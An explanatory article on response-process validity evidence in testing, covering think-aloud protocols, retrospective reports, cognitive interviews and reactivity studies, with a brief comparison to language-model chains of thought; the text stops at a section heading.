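# Think-aloud protocols, cognitive labs and other evidence of how people solve test items, and their counterparts for language models

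## What response-process evidence is and why a test needs it

Response-process evidence is evidence about how people arrive at their answers on a test. A score shows only how many answers were right, so researchers in psychology and education also ask test-takers what they were thinking or record what they did. Test developers use the results to check whether a score means what its users think it means. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods for human test-takers, and some now have counterparts for artificial intelligence systems.

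### One item and three routes to its answer

Take a multiple-choice item from a school algebra test:

> Solve 3(x − 2) = x + 8.
>
> (A) 1  (B) 3.5  (C) 5  (D) 7

The item's author wants students to multiply out the bracket (3x − 6 = x + 8), collect the terms (2x = 14) and divide to get x = 7. Each wrong option is the result of a mistake in this method. A student who forgets to multiply the 2 by 3 gets 5, one who moves the 6 across without changing its sign gets 1, and one who makes the same mistake with the x gets 3.5.

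A student can also try each option in the equation. The left and right sides differ for 1 (−3 and 9), 3.5 (4.5 and 11.5) and 5 (9 and 13), but both equal 15 for 7. This method takes arithmetic and an understanding of what it means for a number to solve an equation, but no rearranging. A student who uses neither method can guess at random, with a one in four chance of being right.

All three students may hand in the same D. Remove the options, and the first still solves the equation, the second has to search by trial and error, and the third has nothing to go on. Averaging over many students does not help either. Imagine two classes of 100 in which nobody makes a slip. In one, 70 students rearrange and 30 guess; in the other, 40 rearrange, 30 substitute and 30 guess. Each class can expect 77.5 correct answers, although 70 students used the algebra in the first and only 40 in the second. (Some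 of the substituters could perhaps have done the algebra and simply took the quicker way. The answers do not settle that.)

### What validity is a property of

How much this matters depends on what the school wants to conclude from the scores. The usual vocabulary for the problem comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US associations publish jointly: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the American Psychological Association. The opening chapter of the 2014 edition, *Validity*, defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure, such as mathematics achievement or depression. Nobody observes a construct directly. Cronbach and Meehl, whose 1955 article gave the idea its standard form, described it as an attribute that psychologists postulate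 and assume is reflected in test performance.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Because validity belongs to the interpretation, the three associations call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. A correct answer to the algebra item is fair evidence that a student knows what a solution is, but weaker evidence that the student can rearrange a linear equation.

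To validate an interpretation of test scores, a researcher states the propositions it depends on and then looks for rival explanations of the scores. The *Validity* chapter divides these explanations into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means that the test misses part of the construct, which can happen because the items don't prompt the relevant mental processes. If most students solve the items on an algebra test by substituting values, the test hardly samples their ability to rearrange equations. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct affects the scores, such as lucky guesses, or heavy wording in a mathematics test when some students are still learning English.

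A response process is what a test-taker does, mentally and visibly, between meeting an item and giving an answer. Definitions vary. Ercikan and Pellegrino, in *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (2017), include thoughts, strategies, approaches and behaviours. Hubley and Zumbo, in a volume of the same year, add emotions and motives and look for the underlying mechanisms. Zumbo, Maddox and Care, in *Process and Product in Computer-Based Assessments*, find no widely accepted definition. They suspect that researchers' methods often determine the definition, since those who work with computer logs tend to think of keystrokes and timings, while those who run interviews think of verbal reports. It is useful to distinguish the process, which is hidden, from the traces it leaves in a transcript or a log, because every method in this field works from those traces.

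### Five sources of evidence

The 2014 *Standards* list five sources of validity evidence. They are not five kinds of validity, and a given interpretation may not need all of them. For the algebra test they would look roughly like this:

- Test content: specialists judge whether the items cover the linear equations in the curriculum.
- Response processes: researchers find out whether students rearrange, substitute or guess.
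- Internal structure: statisticians check whether the items hang together as a single skill would lead one to expect.
- Relations to other variables: scores rise and fall with, say, grades in the next mathematics course.
- Consequences of testing: students whom the school places in an advanced class on the strength of their scores benefit from being there.

In the second imaginary class, evidence from the other four sources could look good. A specialist would see a proper equation. The items would correlate, because students who substitute carefully on one item would do so on the next, and careful arithmetic probably helps in later courses. Ercikan and Pellegrino say the argument for the scores breaks down when items agree well with one another but nothing shows that they engage the intended problem solving.

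Response-process evidence also covers how people score the answers. If judges are supposed to mark an essay on its content, a researcher can check whether handwriting influences their marks.

No newer edition of the *Standards* had appeared by early October 2026, and NCME's *Testing Standards* page still presents the 2014 text as current, but a new edition is in preparation. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) names the people in charge of it. The programme of NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session on 10 April about revising the foundations chapters, which include validity. AERA and NCME used their joint sessions to present proposed changes and hear members' concerns. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, includes a request that the revision deal with artificial intelligence and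 machine learning.

### How response processes entered the Standards

Interest in what happens between question and answer is much older than the *Standards*. Zumbo and colleagues trace it to experiments on reaction time. In 1869 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders treated a mental task as a series of stages, each beginning when the previous one ends. A century later Saul Sternberg used the same assumption to divide reaction times among the stages. In the 1970s psychologists applied this thinking to the items of ability tests. Robert Sternberg, for example, modelled the time people take to solve analogies as the sum of the times taken by a few steps, including encoding the terms and inferring the relation between them.

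Susan Embretson, who had earlier published as Susan Whitely, turned the approach into a claim about validity in 1983. She distinguished two aspects of what a test measures that researchers had treated as one. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer the items. Nomothetic span concerns the network of correlations between the scores and other measures. The algebra test shows why the distinction is useful, since a test's scores can correlate with everything they should even when students solve the items in a way the designers never intended. Construct representation also let researchers check a theory of the process statistically, by testing how well it predicts which items will be hard.

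Samuel Messick, the validity theorist whose work most shaped the later editions, included the same concern in a single concept of validity. One of the several aspects of validity he distinguished in 1995, the substantive aspect, covers the theory of why people respond to the items as they do and the evidence that they actually engage in the processes the theory assumes. He wrote that the simplest ways to get such evidence might be to ask people how they solved the exercises or to have them think aloud during field trials.

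*Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014) traces the idea through successive editions of the *Standards*. The 1954, 1966 and 1974 editions did not treat response processes as a category of validity. The 1985 edition mentioned individual response processes as part of the evidence for a construct, and the 1999 edition made them a separate source of validity evidence. The 1999 requirement, Standard 1.8, was kept almost unchanged as Standard 1.12 in 2014. Padilla and Benítez complain that the 1999 text gave researchers little practical help. Its short list of suggestions mixed up the people who supply the data with the data themselves, and they think this slowed the development of methods.

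### When the evidence matters most

Under Standard 1.12, if the rationale for an interpretation depends on premises about test-takers' psychological processes, the developer should provide theoretical or empirical evidence for those premises. The clearest cases are claims about reasoning or strategy. *Evidence based on Response Processes*, a slide from the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees the United States' national school assessment, gives the example of a test of higher-order thinking. The test's developers would have to show that people are doing more than recalling something from memory.

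Whether a strategy counts as the intended process depends on the construct. Designers of a test of procedural skill in algebra want students to multiply out and collect terms. For a test of mathematical reasoning, however, the *Validity* chapter treats a standard algorithm that fits only the items on the test as something to rule out. On such a test, the student who substitutes might be closer to the intended process than the one who rearranges by rote.

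Michael Kane and Robert Mislevy, in their chapter of Ercikan and Pellegrino's volume, place score interpretations on a continuum. In process-model interpretations, at one end, the score stands for a quantity in an explicit model of how people do a narrow class of tasks, for instance whether a child handles the carry in two-digit addition. Such a score has little meaning if people do not work as the model assumes. Trait interpretations, such as reading ability, are at the other end and rest on performance across a broad domain that no single model covers. Process evidence still helps with trait interpretations, because it can show that readers answer from the passage and not from prior knowledge of its subject.

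Kane and Mislevy's example of checking a process model is a 1998 study by Katz, Martinez, Sheehan and Tatsuoka, which used simulated design problems for architects. The researchers had a model of which skills each problem required. They asked a sample of examinees to think aloud, coded the transcripts against the model, and found 71 per cent of the coded material consistent with it. Kane and Mislevy count this as confirmation. It is reasonable support, but the researchers did not show that the model fit the other 29 per cent.

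Even a plain achievement test assumes that people read the questions and try to answer them. Padilla and Benítez describe how Sireci and colleagues tested this assumption for the Massachusetts Adult Proficiency Tests, which measure adult learners' mathematics and reading. Response times let the researchers largely reject the rival hypotheses that examinees guessed without reading, did not take the test seriously or ran out of time. Comparisons between groups also assume that the groups answer questions through the same processes, which is not always true. In 2012, Castillo and Padilla interviewed people about a questionnaire on family support and found that those who lived alone went through different processes in answering from those who lived with others. A difference in scores between two such groups is therefore hard to interpret as a difference in support.

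A test used only for prediction needs less response-process evidence. Suppose a college only wants to know who will pass its first-year statistics course. It doesn't need to know how students solved the algebra items if the scores predict who passes and students who substitute pass as often as students with the same score who rearrange. The 2014 *Standards* allow for this, stating that in many cases the argument for a test includes no claim about process, and that a mathematical problem may have several legitimate routes to its solution. *Think Alouds* (Bostic, 2021) quotes that passage but adds that researchers in mathematics and science education may want to know about strategies as well as success.

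Ercikan and Pellegrino go further, arguing that without support from response processes, the other types of evidence have "questionable value". This seems too strong as a general rule, since a well-replicated prediction is useful even if no one understands why it holds. But a narrower version of the claim does hold for predictive uses, because researchers establish a correlation in a population with a certain mix of strategies, and that mix can change. If a coaching firm teaches every applicant to substitute, scores will go up, and the old correlation may no longer hold. Process evidence could reveal the change before enough students had failed the course to show it.

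Some newer tests also score the process itself. Ercikan, Guo and Por, in a chapter published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, discuss digital assessments that target both the solution and the way the test-taker reached it. Such tests need more evidence to support their scores, because a log of clicks then needs validating just as an answer does. Zumbo and colleagues suspect that listing process data as a source of validity evidence has led researchers to neglect validating the data themselves. Timestamps and gaze coordinates can be hard to interpret despite their apparent precision. A long pause, for example, may mean careful thought, confusion or a wandering mind.

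### Language models as test-takers

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by generating a continuation piece by piece. Researchers score such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items, often exam questions. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. As with students, a model's answer of D to the algebra item does not show how the model reached it. The model may have worked through the rearrangement, checked the options, or reproduced an answer that appeared with the item in its training text. A chain of thought that sets out the rearrangement looks much like the transcript of a student thinking aloud, but it does not establish that the model reached D that way.

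Researchers can ask people how they solve test items by having them think aloud during the task, describe their thinking afterwards (retrospective reports) or answer an interviewer's questions (cognitive interviews). They can also gather evidence that doesn't depend on the test-taker's own account, from response times, eye tracking, log files, statistical models of item difficulty and studies of how raters score.

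## How verbal reports are collected: thinking aloud, recalling afterwards and answering probes

A student who has just solved an item can tell a researcher only what she was aware of and still remembers, and what she says depends on how the researcher asks. Most of the rules for collecting verbal reports come from a theory of what people can put into words, which Ericsson and Simon (1980) set out in *Verbal Reports as Data*. At the time, many psychologists dismissed such reports as introspection, useful for suggesting ideas but not for testing them.

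They replied that psychologists already relied on what people say. To find out whether someone has solved a problem, an experimenter asks for the solution rather than a yes or no, because someone could hardly state the solution without having found it. A report of an intermediate step could also be evidence if it was specific and agreed with whatever else the researcher knew about the task. But researchers would first need to explain how people produce such reports.

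### What people can put into words

In Ericsson and Simon's model, short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, up to perhaps four familiar items at once. The person can speak these items directly. As attention moves on, new items displace the old ones. Some reach long-term memory before they are displaced, but storing a new combination takes 8 to 10 seconds, and the person may later fail to find it or confuse it with something similar.

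People cannot report mental processes that bypass short-term memory, such as recognising a familiar word or carrying out a routine they have practised until it is automatic.

Ericsson and Simon give the example of multiplying 17 by 45 mentally. At various points, a person doing this would hold in mind the 45, the 17, the 7, the 3 to carry, the first product (315) and the answer (765), and could say any of them aloud. Adults doing a simple sum such as 3 + 4 have no intermediate steps to report, because they retrieve the answer from long-term memory.

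The model distinguishes three levels of verbal report. A student working on 17 × 45 might produce all of them:

- Level 1: the student says something that is already in words in her mind. "Three hundred and fifteen."
- Level 2: the student holds the information in some other form and has to find words for it. If she is picturing the sum as it would look on paper, she might say, "The forty-five goes underneath, one place to the left."
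- Level 3: the student filters, infers or explains before speaking. "I'm starting with the seven because you always do the units first."

Level 3 includes asking people to report only one kind of thought. Drivers who have to report every hazard they notice, for instance, must keep checking whether what they have just seen counts as a hazard.

Ericsson and Simon predicted that Level 1 reports would leave both the course and the speed of thinking unchanged, and that Level 2 reports might slow it down. Level 3 reports could change its course, since people have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. (Russo and colleagues tested such predictions experimentally, and Fox, Ericsson and Best later pooled the evidence in a meta-analysis.)

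The same words can belong to different levels, and a transcript may not show which one applies. The student's "because" is at Level 1 if she was reminding herself to do the units first. It is at Level 3 only if she worked out the reason for the listener's benefit.

### A think-aloud session

A think-aloud session usually involves one participant and one interviewer. The interviewer tells the participant that the task comes first, and to say whatever comes to mind while doing it without describing or explaining these thoughts to anyone. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, regard undisturbed focus on the task as perhaps the most important condition for a good report.

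Students find thinking aloud without explaining harder than it sounds, because they are so used to explaining themselves. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommend simple practice tasks, such as multiplying 24 by 36 mentally. Typical remarks are "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". The steps are easy to recover from these fragments. Six fours are 24, so the 2 carries; six twos plus 2 make 14, which gives 144; and thirty times 24 is 720. Such fragments are a good sign that the participant has stopped explaining, because nobody would explain the calculation to a friend that way.

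The participant then works through the real items while the interviewer records the session. If the participant is silent for more than about ten seconds, the interviewer says "keep talking" and nothing else. Afterwards someone transcribes the recording to produce the verbal protocol, which researchers divide into segments and then code. Software can also collect the reports automatically. *Digital Module 12* (Leighton and Lehman, 2020), a short course for measurement specialists, demonstrates one such tool.

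When a student goes quiet, the interviewer says only "keep talking", because asking for reasons can change how the student solves the item. Suppose a student is solving the algebra item from the previous section, 3(x − 2) = x + 8, by trying each option in the equation, and goes quiet after the second. If the interviewer says "keep talking", she goes on to try the third option aloud. But if the interviewer asks "Why did you do that?", she has to come up with a reason, which she may not have had in mind. While doing so, she might decide that trying the options looks like cheating and start rearranging the equation instead. The transcript would then show the intended process, but only because of the interviewer's question. In Ericsson and Simon's 1980 review, protocols from plain think-aloud instructions generally contained no motives or reasons, which suggests that people don't attend to their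 reasons much while they work.

### Recalling afterwards

To avoid disturbing the task at all, a researcher can wait until it is over and then ask what the person remembers. Under the model, it is best to ask immediately, while some of the material is still in short-term memory and can cue the rest, and to use short tasks. Wang (2011), in *Evaluating the Consistency of Verbal Reports and the Use of Cognitive Models*, reports that Ericsson and Simon later limited accurate recall to tasks lasting between half a second and ten seconds. Most mathematics test items take longer, so retrospective reports on them will usually be partly reconstructions.

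Concurrent and retrospective reports also tend to differ in content. Wang describes a study by Taylor and Dionne in which concurrent reports contained more about the actions people took, while retrospective reports contained more about their beliefs and about when a given action is appropriate. Kuusela and Paul, who studied decisions, found more task-relevant statements in concurrent reports but thought retrospective reports were better for learning about the final choice. Researchers often collect both and compare them. Agreement between the two is reassuring, but a participant who gave a tidied-up account the first time can repeat it the second time.

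It also matters whether the question is about one item or the whole test. A person asked at the end of a long session "How did you do these tasks?" might recall a method she knowingly used throughout. But she might also generalise from one or two items she remembers, redo an item mentally and describe that, or draw on general knowledge of how one ought to do such tasks. Ericsson and Simon point out that the researcher cannot easily tell which of these happened. (Nisbett and Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often use such general knowledge to explain their behaviour.) Researchers can instead ask about a particular occasion. In research that Flanagan described in 1954, interviewers asked pilots back from combat to think of one time in the air when they had felt acutely disoriented, and then to say what they saw, heard or felt that brought it on.

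In a replay-cued report, the participant watches a record of her own work, such as her keystrokes or the path of her gaze, and says what she was thinking at the time. The replay can help her remember that particular occasion, and it restores the order of events, which people tend to forget. However, she may also use it to guess. If she sees herself return to the question three times, she may say that she was confused, as any other viewer might, even if she doesn't remember being confused.

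Arieli-Attali, Katz and Cayton-Hodges (2023), in *The Many Faces of Cognitive Labs in Educational Measurement*, sort the techniques by purpose. They argue that only uninterrupted thinking aloud can trace the thought process itself, and even that only partly. The table follows their classification, with immediate retrospective reports in a separate row.

| Technique | When the person speaks | What the interviewer adds | Main use |
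|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | During the task | A reminder to keep talking | Following the steps of a solution |
| Immediate retrospective report | Just after the task | A request for everything the person remembers | Checking and supplementing a think-aloud report |
| Replay-cued report | After the task, while watching a recording of it | The recording, sometimes with questions | Explanations and reflections |
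| Cognitive interview | During the task, and often after it | Scripted or spontaneous probes | Finding misreadings and misconceptions |

### Probes and the cognitive interview

The cognitive interview comes mainly from survey research, where the usual worry is that respondents understand a question differently from the person who wrote it. Survey researchers adapted it from the think-aloud method, and Gordon Willis's 2005 handbook is a standard guide. The interviewer listens to the answer and also uses probes to ask about the question itself. Some probes are scripted, so that every respondent hears the same ones and the researcher can compare replies. Others are spontaneous, which lets the interviewer follow up on anything unexpected but depends more on the interviewer's skill.

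Many probes target one of the four steps in answering a question that the psychologist Roger Tourangeau distinguished in 1984. One question that could be probed this way is "How often did you study mathematics at home last month?", with the options "never", "sometimes" and "often".

1. Comprehension: the respondent works out what the question means. A probe might be "What did you count as studying?"
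2. Retrieval: she recalls relevant facts. "What came to mind when you thought about last month?"
3. Judgement: she combines what she recalled into an estimate. "Did you count the days or make a rough guess?"
4. Response: she fits the estimate to the options, and may adjust it to make a better impression. "How did you decide between 'sometimes' and 'often'?"

The steps fit a survey question better than a test item. A student solving an equation also has to understand the question and pick an option, but the researcher is mostly interested in what happens in between, which the terms "retrieval" and "judgement" barely describe.

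The wording of a probe affects how strong the answer is as evidence. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of learning that someone used a certain subgoal. The interviewer can name the subgoal and ask whether the person used it, ask whether the person used any subgoals and which, or hear the person mention it unprompted. The logical content is the same each time, but the evidence gets stronger from the first to the last. People can say yes to the first question without consulting their memory. To answer the second, they have to come up with the subgoal themselves, although they can still infer from the question what sort of answer the interviewer hopes for.

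Evidence from surveys suggests that this is a practical problem. In *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews*, Conrad et al. compared directive probes, which suggest a particular interpretation of the question to the respondent, with an approach that did not. They concluded that directive probes can encourage people to agree with whatever the interviewer suggests. Respondents who did not get directive probes volunteered alternative interpretations more than four times as often as those who did. The effects were particularly strong among younger respondents and those with less education, which is a concern when such probes are used with schoolchildren.

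Questions asked only after an item is finished can still affect how people think, because most sessions include more than one item. Ericsson and Simon warned that people may change how they work on later items to have something to tell the interviewer. Arieli-Attali and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Dolan and colleagues had students think aloud on new kinds of computer-based items and then interviewed them about the interface. Dolan and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure kept drawing attention to the items' unusual features, so the students probably explored the interface more than they would have in a real test. Arieli-Attali and colleagues conclude that researchers should study the solution process and the interface separately.

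### Problem solving and comprehension

Test developers often call all of these sessions cognitive laboratories. Jacqueline Leighton, an educational measurement researcher at the University of Alberta, uses the term more narrowly. In her course with Lehman, think-aloud interviews measure problem solving and cognitive labs measure comprehension, and the two require different questions.

Her reasoning follows from the memory model. Problem solving means manipulating information in working memory (roughly, short-term memory in use), where it soon disappears, so the report has to be concurrent and the interviewer has to avoid interfering. The researcher should also have a model of the expected steps beforehand and check the transcripts against it. For the algebra item, the model might be to multiply out the bracket, collect the terms and divide. Comprehension draws on knowledge in long-term memory,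 which lasts, so the interviewer can ask for elaboration before or after the answer and build the model from the replies. When Leighton and Bisanz studied what children and university students understood about the ozone layer, they used a structured list of questions with follow-ups such as "Is there anything else you can tell me about the ozone layer?" Such a question does little harm in a study of comprehension, but it would spoil a record of someone solving an equation.

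The distinction is a useful rule for when to interrupt. It is less convincing as a way to classify test items, since a student has to understand a word problem before solving it and may fail at either step. A sensible compromise is to let students finish the item undisturbed and ask about the wording afterwards, though this has the drawback Dolan and colleagues ran into.

Leighton complains that researchers often cite Ericsson and Simon to justify sessions that break their rules. A study that asks students afterwards to explain their solutions may be a good way to learn what they understand, but it is weak evidence of how they solved the items.

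### How the items and the interviewer affect the report

The choice of items limits what a report can contain. If an item is too easy, the student solves it by routine and has little to say. If it is too hard, solving it takes up all her working memory and she stops talking. Researchers therefore recommend items that are moderately difficult for the students taking part, because an item that suits a struggling student may be automatic for a strong one.

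Much of the early evidence came from laboratory puzzles rather than achievement tests. On achievement tests, students know there is a right answer and may worry about looking foolish. In a 2013 study, Leighton varied the difficulty of the items and what students believed about the interviewer's knowledge. Her results indicated that students' responses may be less accurate when they think the interviewer is an expert in the subject, and that items that are too easy or too difficult could make their reports less consistent. She has since recommended that interviewers start by saying they are not experts in the subject.

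Wang, whose thesis Leighton supervised, studied the same two factors along with student achievement. Seventy-one Grade 12 students from two high schools gave concurrent and retrospective reports on 15 multiple-choice items from the Alberta Pure Mathematics Diploma Examination. Wang compared both reports with flowcharts of the knowledge and skills that moderate- and high-ability students were expected to use. High achievers gave more consistent reports than moderate achievers. A validation study that relies on the most articulate volunteers could therefore make the method look more dependable than it is.

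Other characteristics of the interviewer may matter. Wang describes a 1990 experiment by Norris in which male and female students did equally well on a critical-thinking test with one interviewer, but male students did better with another. With only two interviewers, it is impossible to tell which difference between them might explain the result.

Lutsyk (2019), in *The Effects of Cognitive Ability, Motivation and Perception of Interview*, studied 66 undergraduates who thought aloud. Their accuracy was related to how comfortable they said they were with the interview and to their attitudes towards mistakes. Cognitive ability, motivation and anxiety had no significant effect. I would not read much into the result for ability, given the small sample, and doing well could as easily lead to comfort as follow from it.

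### A complete study: the verbal Cognitive Reflection Test

The Cognitive Reflection Test is a short test of whether people question the first answer that occurs to them. Each item has a lure, a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In one item from the verbal version, you overtake the runner in second place and have to say what place you are in. Many people think of first, but the answer is second. Psychologists usually take a correct answer as a sign that the person reflected and the lure as a sign that they didn't, which is a claim about response processes.

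Earlier think-aloud work had cast doubt on that claim for the original, mathematical test. In 77 per cent of correct responses, people started with the correct answer, and in 39 per cent of lured responses, they reflected and still chose the lure. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) asked whether a ten-item verbal test that depends less on mathematical ability would do better. They ran two studies with 201 people in all.

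For the first study, the researchers recruited 99 people on a university campus in the south-eastern United States and randomly assigned them to take the test with or without thinking aloud. The 47 in the think-aloud group heard the instructions from a researcher, could ask questions, and practised by reading out a sentence and a random number, which the team later used to match each anonymous recording to that person's answers. A smartphone recorded the session, and the researcher reminded people to think aloud when necessary.

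Two student raters who did not know the hypotheses, and then Byrd, judged each response before learning the final answer. They noted whether the person reconsidered an initial response and whether they gave a reason for or against any response, either of which could count towards reflection. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.59 for reconsidering and 0.43 for giving reasons, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

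The second study repeated the think-aloud condition online with 102 people, using a platform that recorded their speech. This time Byrd rated all the responses alone, so there is no check on those ratings.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with reflection | 80.2% | 68.5% |
| Correct answers without reflection | 19.8% | 31.5% |
| Lured answers without reflection | 71.5% | 75.8% |
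| Lured answers with reflection | 28.5% | 24.2% |

The usual interpretation therefore holds for most responses, and people whose recordings showed more reflection also got more items right. These results are decent support for using the total score to compare groups, but much weaker support for calling one person reflective because of one correct answer, which would be wrong between a fifth and a third of the time.

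These percentages depend on what people said aloud. In the raters' example of a correct answer without reflection, the person says only "2nd". That person may have silently considered and rejected first place, so the share of unreflective correct answers could be too high. Conversely, "I want to say 1st but, umm, yeah, 1st" counts as reflection, though it might be only hesitation.

After each answer, Byrd and colleagues also named the lure and asked everyone whether it had occurred to them at any point. This is the first and weakest of Ericsson and Simon's three kinds of probe, and from it participants learned early on that the items had tempting wrong answers. Byrd and colleagues found no sign that people improved over the course of the test. Still, both groups answered these questions, so the comparison between thinking aloud and working silently was not made under ordinary test conditions.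 It showed no difference in scores, but with 47 people in one group and 52 in the other, it could have missed a modest one.

When probed, people who gave more correct answers reported considering fewer lures. This casts some doubt on the idea that people get these items right by correcting a first impulse. Many of the correct answers that the raters classed as reflective may have come from people who gave a reason for the right answer without being tempted by the wrong one.

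In about 27 per cent of the campus recordings and 17 per cent of the online ones, people mentioned without being asked that they had seen at least one of the items before, in one case on TikTok. They scored about one standard deviation higher than the others in each study. Some of their correct answers may have come more from memory than from reflection, which the scores alone would not have shown.

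## Whether asking for reasoning changes the answer, in people and in models

Students normally take exams in silence, so a think-aloud transcript shows how they solve an item only if they would have solved it the same way without speaking. Having to report their thoughts may lead people to give different answers, or to reach the same answers more slowly or by a different method. Such changes in performance or process are called reactivity.

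The basic test for reactivity gives the same items to people who think aloud and to a control group who work silently, then compares their accuracy and times. This comparison can miss a change of method, since students who switch from rearranging an equation to trying out the options may be right just as often. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, cite an experiment on consumer choice by Biehal and Chakravarti. Talking did not change which product people chose, but those who talked compared the products more by their features and less by brand.

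### An experiment with four tasks

Russo and colleagues began by reviewing 14 earlier studies that had used proper think-aloud instructions. Seven were designed to test for reactivity, and in four of those seven, people who thought aloud took longer or solved fewer problems in a fixed time. The other seven included only an incidental check and found no reactivity, but they were smaller, and some reported only accuracy or only time. Russo and colleagues also worried that experimenters whose protocols turned out to be reactive had not published them.

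For their own experiment they paid 24 students to attend five two-hour sessions. The students spent the first session practising all the reporting methods on a number puzzle. In each of the other four they did 45 scored problems of one kind under one condition, which was silence, thinking aloud or one of the retrospective reports described below. The four tasks were:

- Gambles: choosing the gamble with the higher expected payoff, for example between a 0.32 chance of $6.90 (worth $2.21 on average) and a 0.54 chance of $4.30 (worth $2.32).
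- Mental addition: adding three three-digit numbers column by column from the right, without going back.
- Anagrams: rearranging five letters, such as GORRI, into a word.
- Raven's matrices: picking the figure that completes a pattern in a three-by-three grid, a common test of reasoning ability.

According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, thinking aloud should not affect accuracy on gambles or anagrams, because people already hold the relevant information in words. It might affect accuracy on Raven's matrices, where they have to turn pictures into words, and on mental addition, where partial sums already fill short-term memory.

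| Task | Effect on accuracy expected from the theory | Change in proportion correct when thinking aloud | Time in silence | Time thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | None | +0.20 | 33.8 s | 41.2 s |
| Mental addition | Possible | −0.14 | 14.8 s | 15.9 s |
| Anagrams | None | Not significant | 14.2 s | 20.4 s |
| Raven's matrices | Possible | Not significant | 35.8 s | 38.4 s |

The times are averages for correctly solved problems. Students were slower on all four tasks when they thought aloud, but the difference was significant only for gambles and anagrams.

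Ericsson and Simon had warned about tasks like the addition, so the loss there fits their theory, but the gain on gambles does not. Russo and colleagues speculate that multiplying decimals mentally is tedious, and that students take fewer shortcuts when they know someone will hear their working. If they are right, the silent group may not be the best standard for comparison, because students in a real examination also have a reason to take care.

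The direction of these effects is more useful than their exact sizes, which are uncertain. On each task, six students worked silently and six others thought aloud. The analysis allowed for some students being better than others overall, but not for some being especially good at sums, and one or two such students could shift a group's accuracy considerably.

### Reports given after the problem

In the retrospective conditions, students solved each problem silently and reported their thoughts immediately afterwards. In one session, half of them reported with only their answer in front of them and half with the problem in view again. In another session, all the students saw the problem with a replay of their own eye movements.

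Students who saw only their answer seem to have forgotten a great deal. Compared with students who thought aloud, they made from 25 per cent fewer statements on addition to 74 per cent fewer on Raven's matrices. On the addition task, they made 82 per cent fewer statements about early steps and 30 per cent fewer about the final steps. This makes sense if people remember the end of a solution better than the steps that led to it.

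Seeing the problem again had the opposite effect on addition, where students then made an average of 13.3 statements per problem, compared with 10.1 when thinking aloud. Some had probably redone the sum and described that. They may also have remembered steps that people leave out when they have to add and talk at once. Russo and colleagues had no independent record of what anyone thought, and used the think-aloud reports as their standard even on addition, where thinking aloud had changed performance.

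Asking students to report their thinking only afterwards did not prevent reactivity either. Accuracy in the retrospective conditions mostly moved in the same direction as in the think-aloud condition, although the students worked in silence. They knew they would have to report, and may have taken more care or tried to memorise a few steps.

### What an average near zero can hide

The most comprehensive evidence on reactivity is a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, which combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. If about half of a silent group solves an item, a correlation of that size means roughly three percentage points fewer would solve it while thinking aloud. People who had to describe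 or explain their thoughts did better than silent controls, and all forms of reporting tended to slow people down. These results agree well with what Ericsson and Simon predicted in 1980, though Ericsson was testing his own theory.

The meta-analysis is good evidence that thinking aloud does no general harm, but much weaker evidence about any particular task, because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, the large gain on gambles offset the large loss on addition, and accuracy averaged over the four tasks did not differ significantly between thinking aloud and silence.

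Fox and colleagues checked whether the type of task mattered, and found no reactivity after allowing for whether the task was mainly visual. But gambles and mental addition would presumably both count as non-visual, so this check would not have separated them.

Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, also argue that the effect may depend on the task, and their main example suggests that it depends on the person too. Older adults who thought aloud while solving Raven's matrices scored about 11 IQ points higher than those who worked silently, a difference of nearly three quarters of a standard deviation on most IQ scales. Younger adults did not benefit, and thinking aloud made no difference on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. The researchers suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for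 this. A developer who used think-aloud sessions to study how older people solve such a test would see them perform much better than they normally do.

### A larger test

A small experiment cannot reliably detect a difference of three or four percentage points. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 700 people online, which was feasible because software transcribed and coded the recordings. They assigned 640 to think aloud and 60 to a control group that was not told to. Everyone played the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 can be combined as (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems.

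People thinking aloud solved 49 per cent of the problems, compared with 53 per cent of the same problems for the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). They also took longer, at 125.1 seconds per problem compared with 117.7 (p = 0.008).

Wurgaft and colleagues then asked whether thinking aloud changed which problems were hard. If it made people solve the problems differently, some problems would probably become relatively easier and others relatively harder. They split the think-aloud participants at random into two groups and found a correlation of 0.83 between the groups' success rates on each problem. The correlation between think-aloud and control participants was 0.79, which was not significantly different. This is a better test of process than overall accuracy, although it would miss a change in method that left the same problems hard.

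The four-point gap is about what a correlation of −0.03 would produce, so the experiment fits the meta-analysis whether or not the gap is real. Some of the gap may come from the time limit, since people who work more slowly run out of time more often. The true gap could also be larger than four points. Wurgaft and colleagues dropped nearly a fifth of the think-aloud trials because the recording contained nothing relevant to the task. If some of those participants had stopped trying, removing them would have raised the think-aloud group's success rate, and they had no similar way to remove unmotivated people from the control group. The size of the control group also limits how precisely the difference can be estimated.

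### Faces, insight problems and Ericsson's reply

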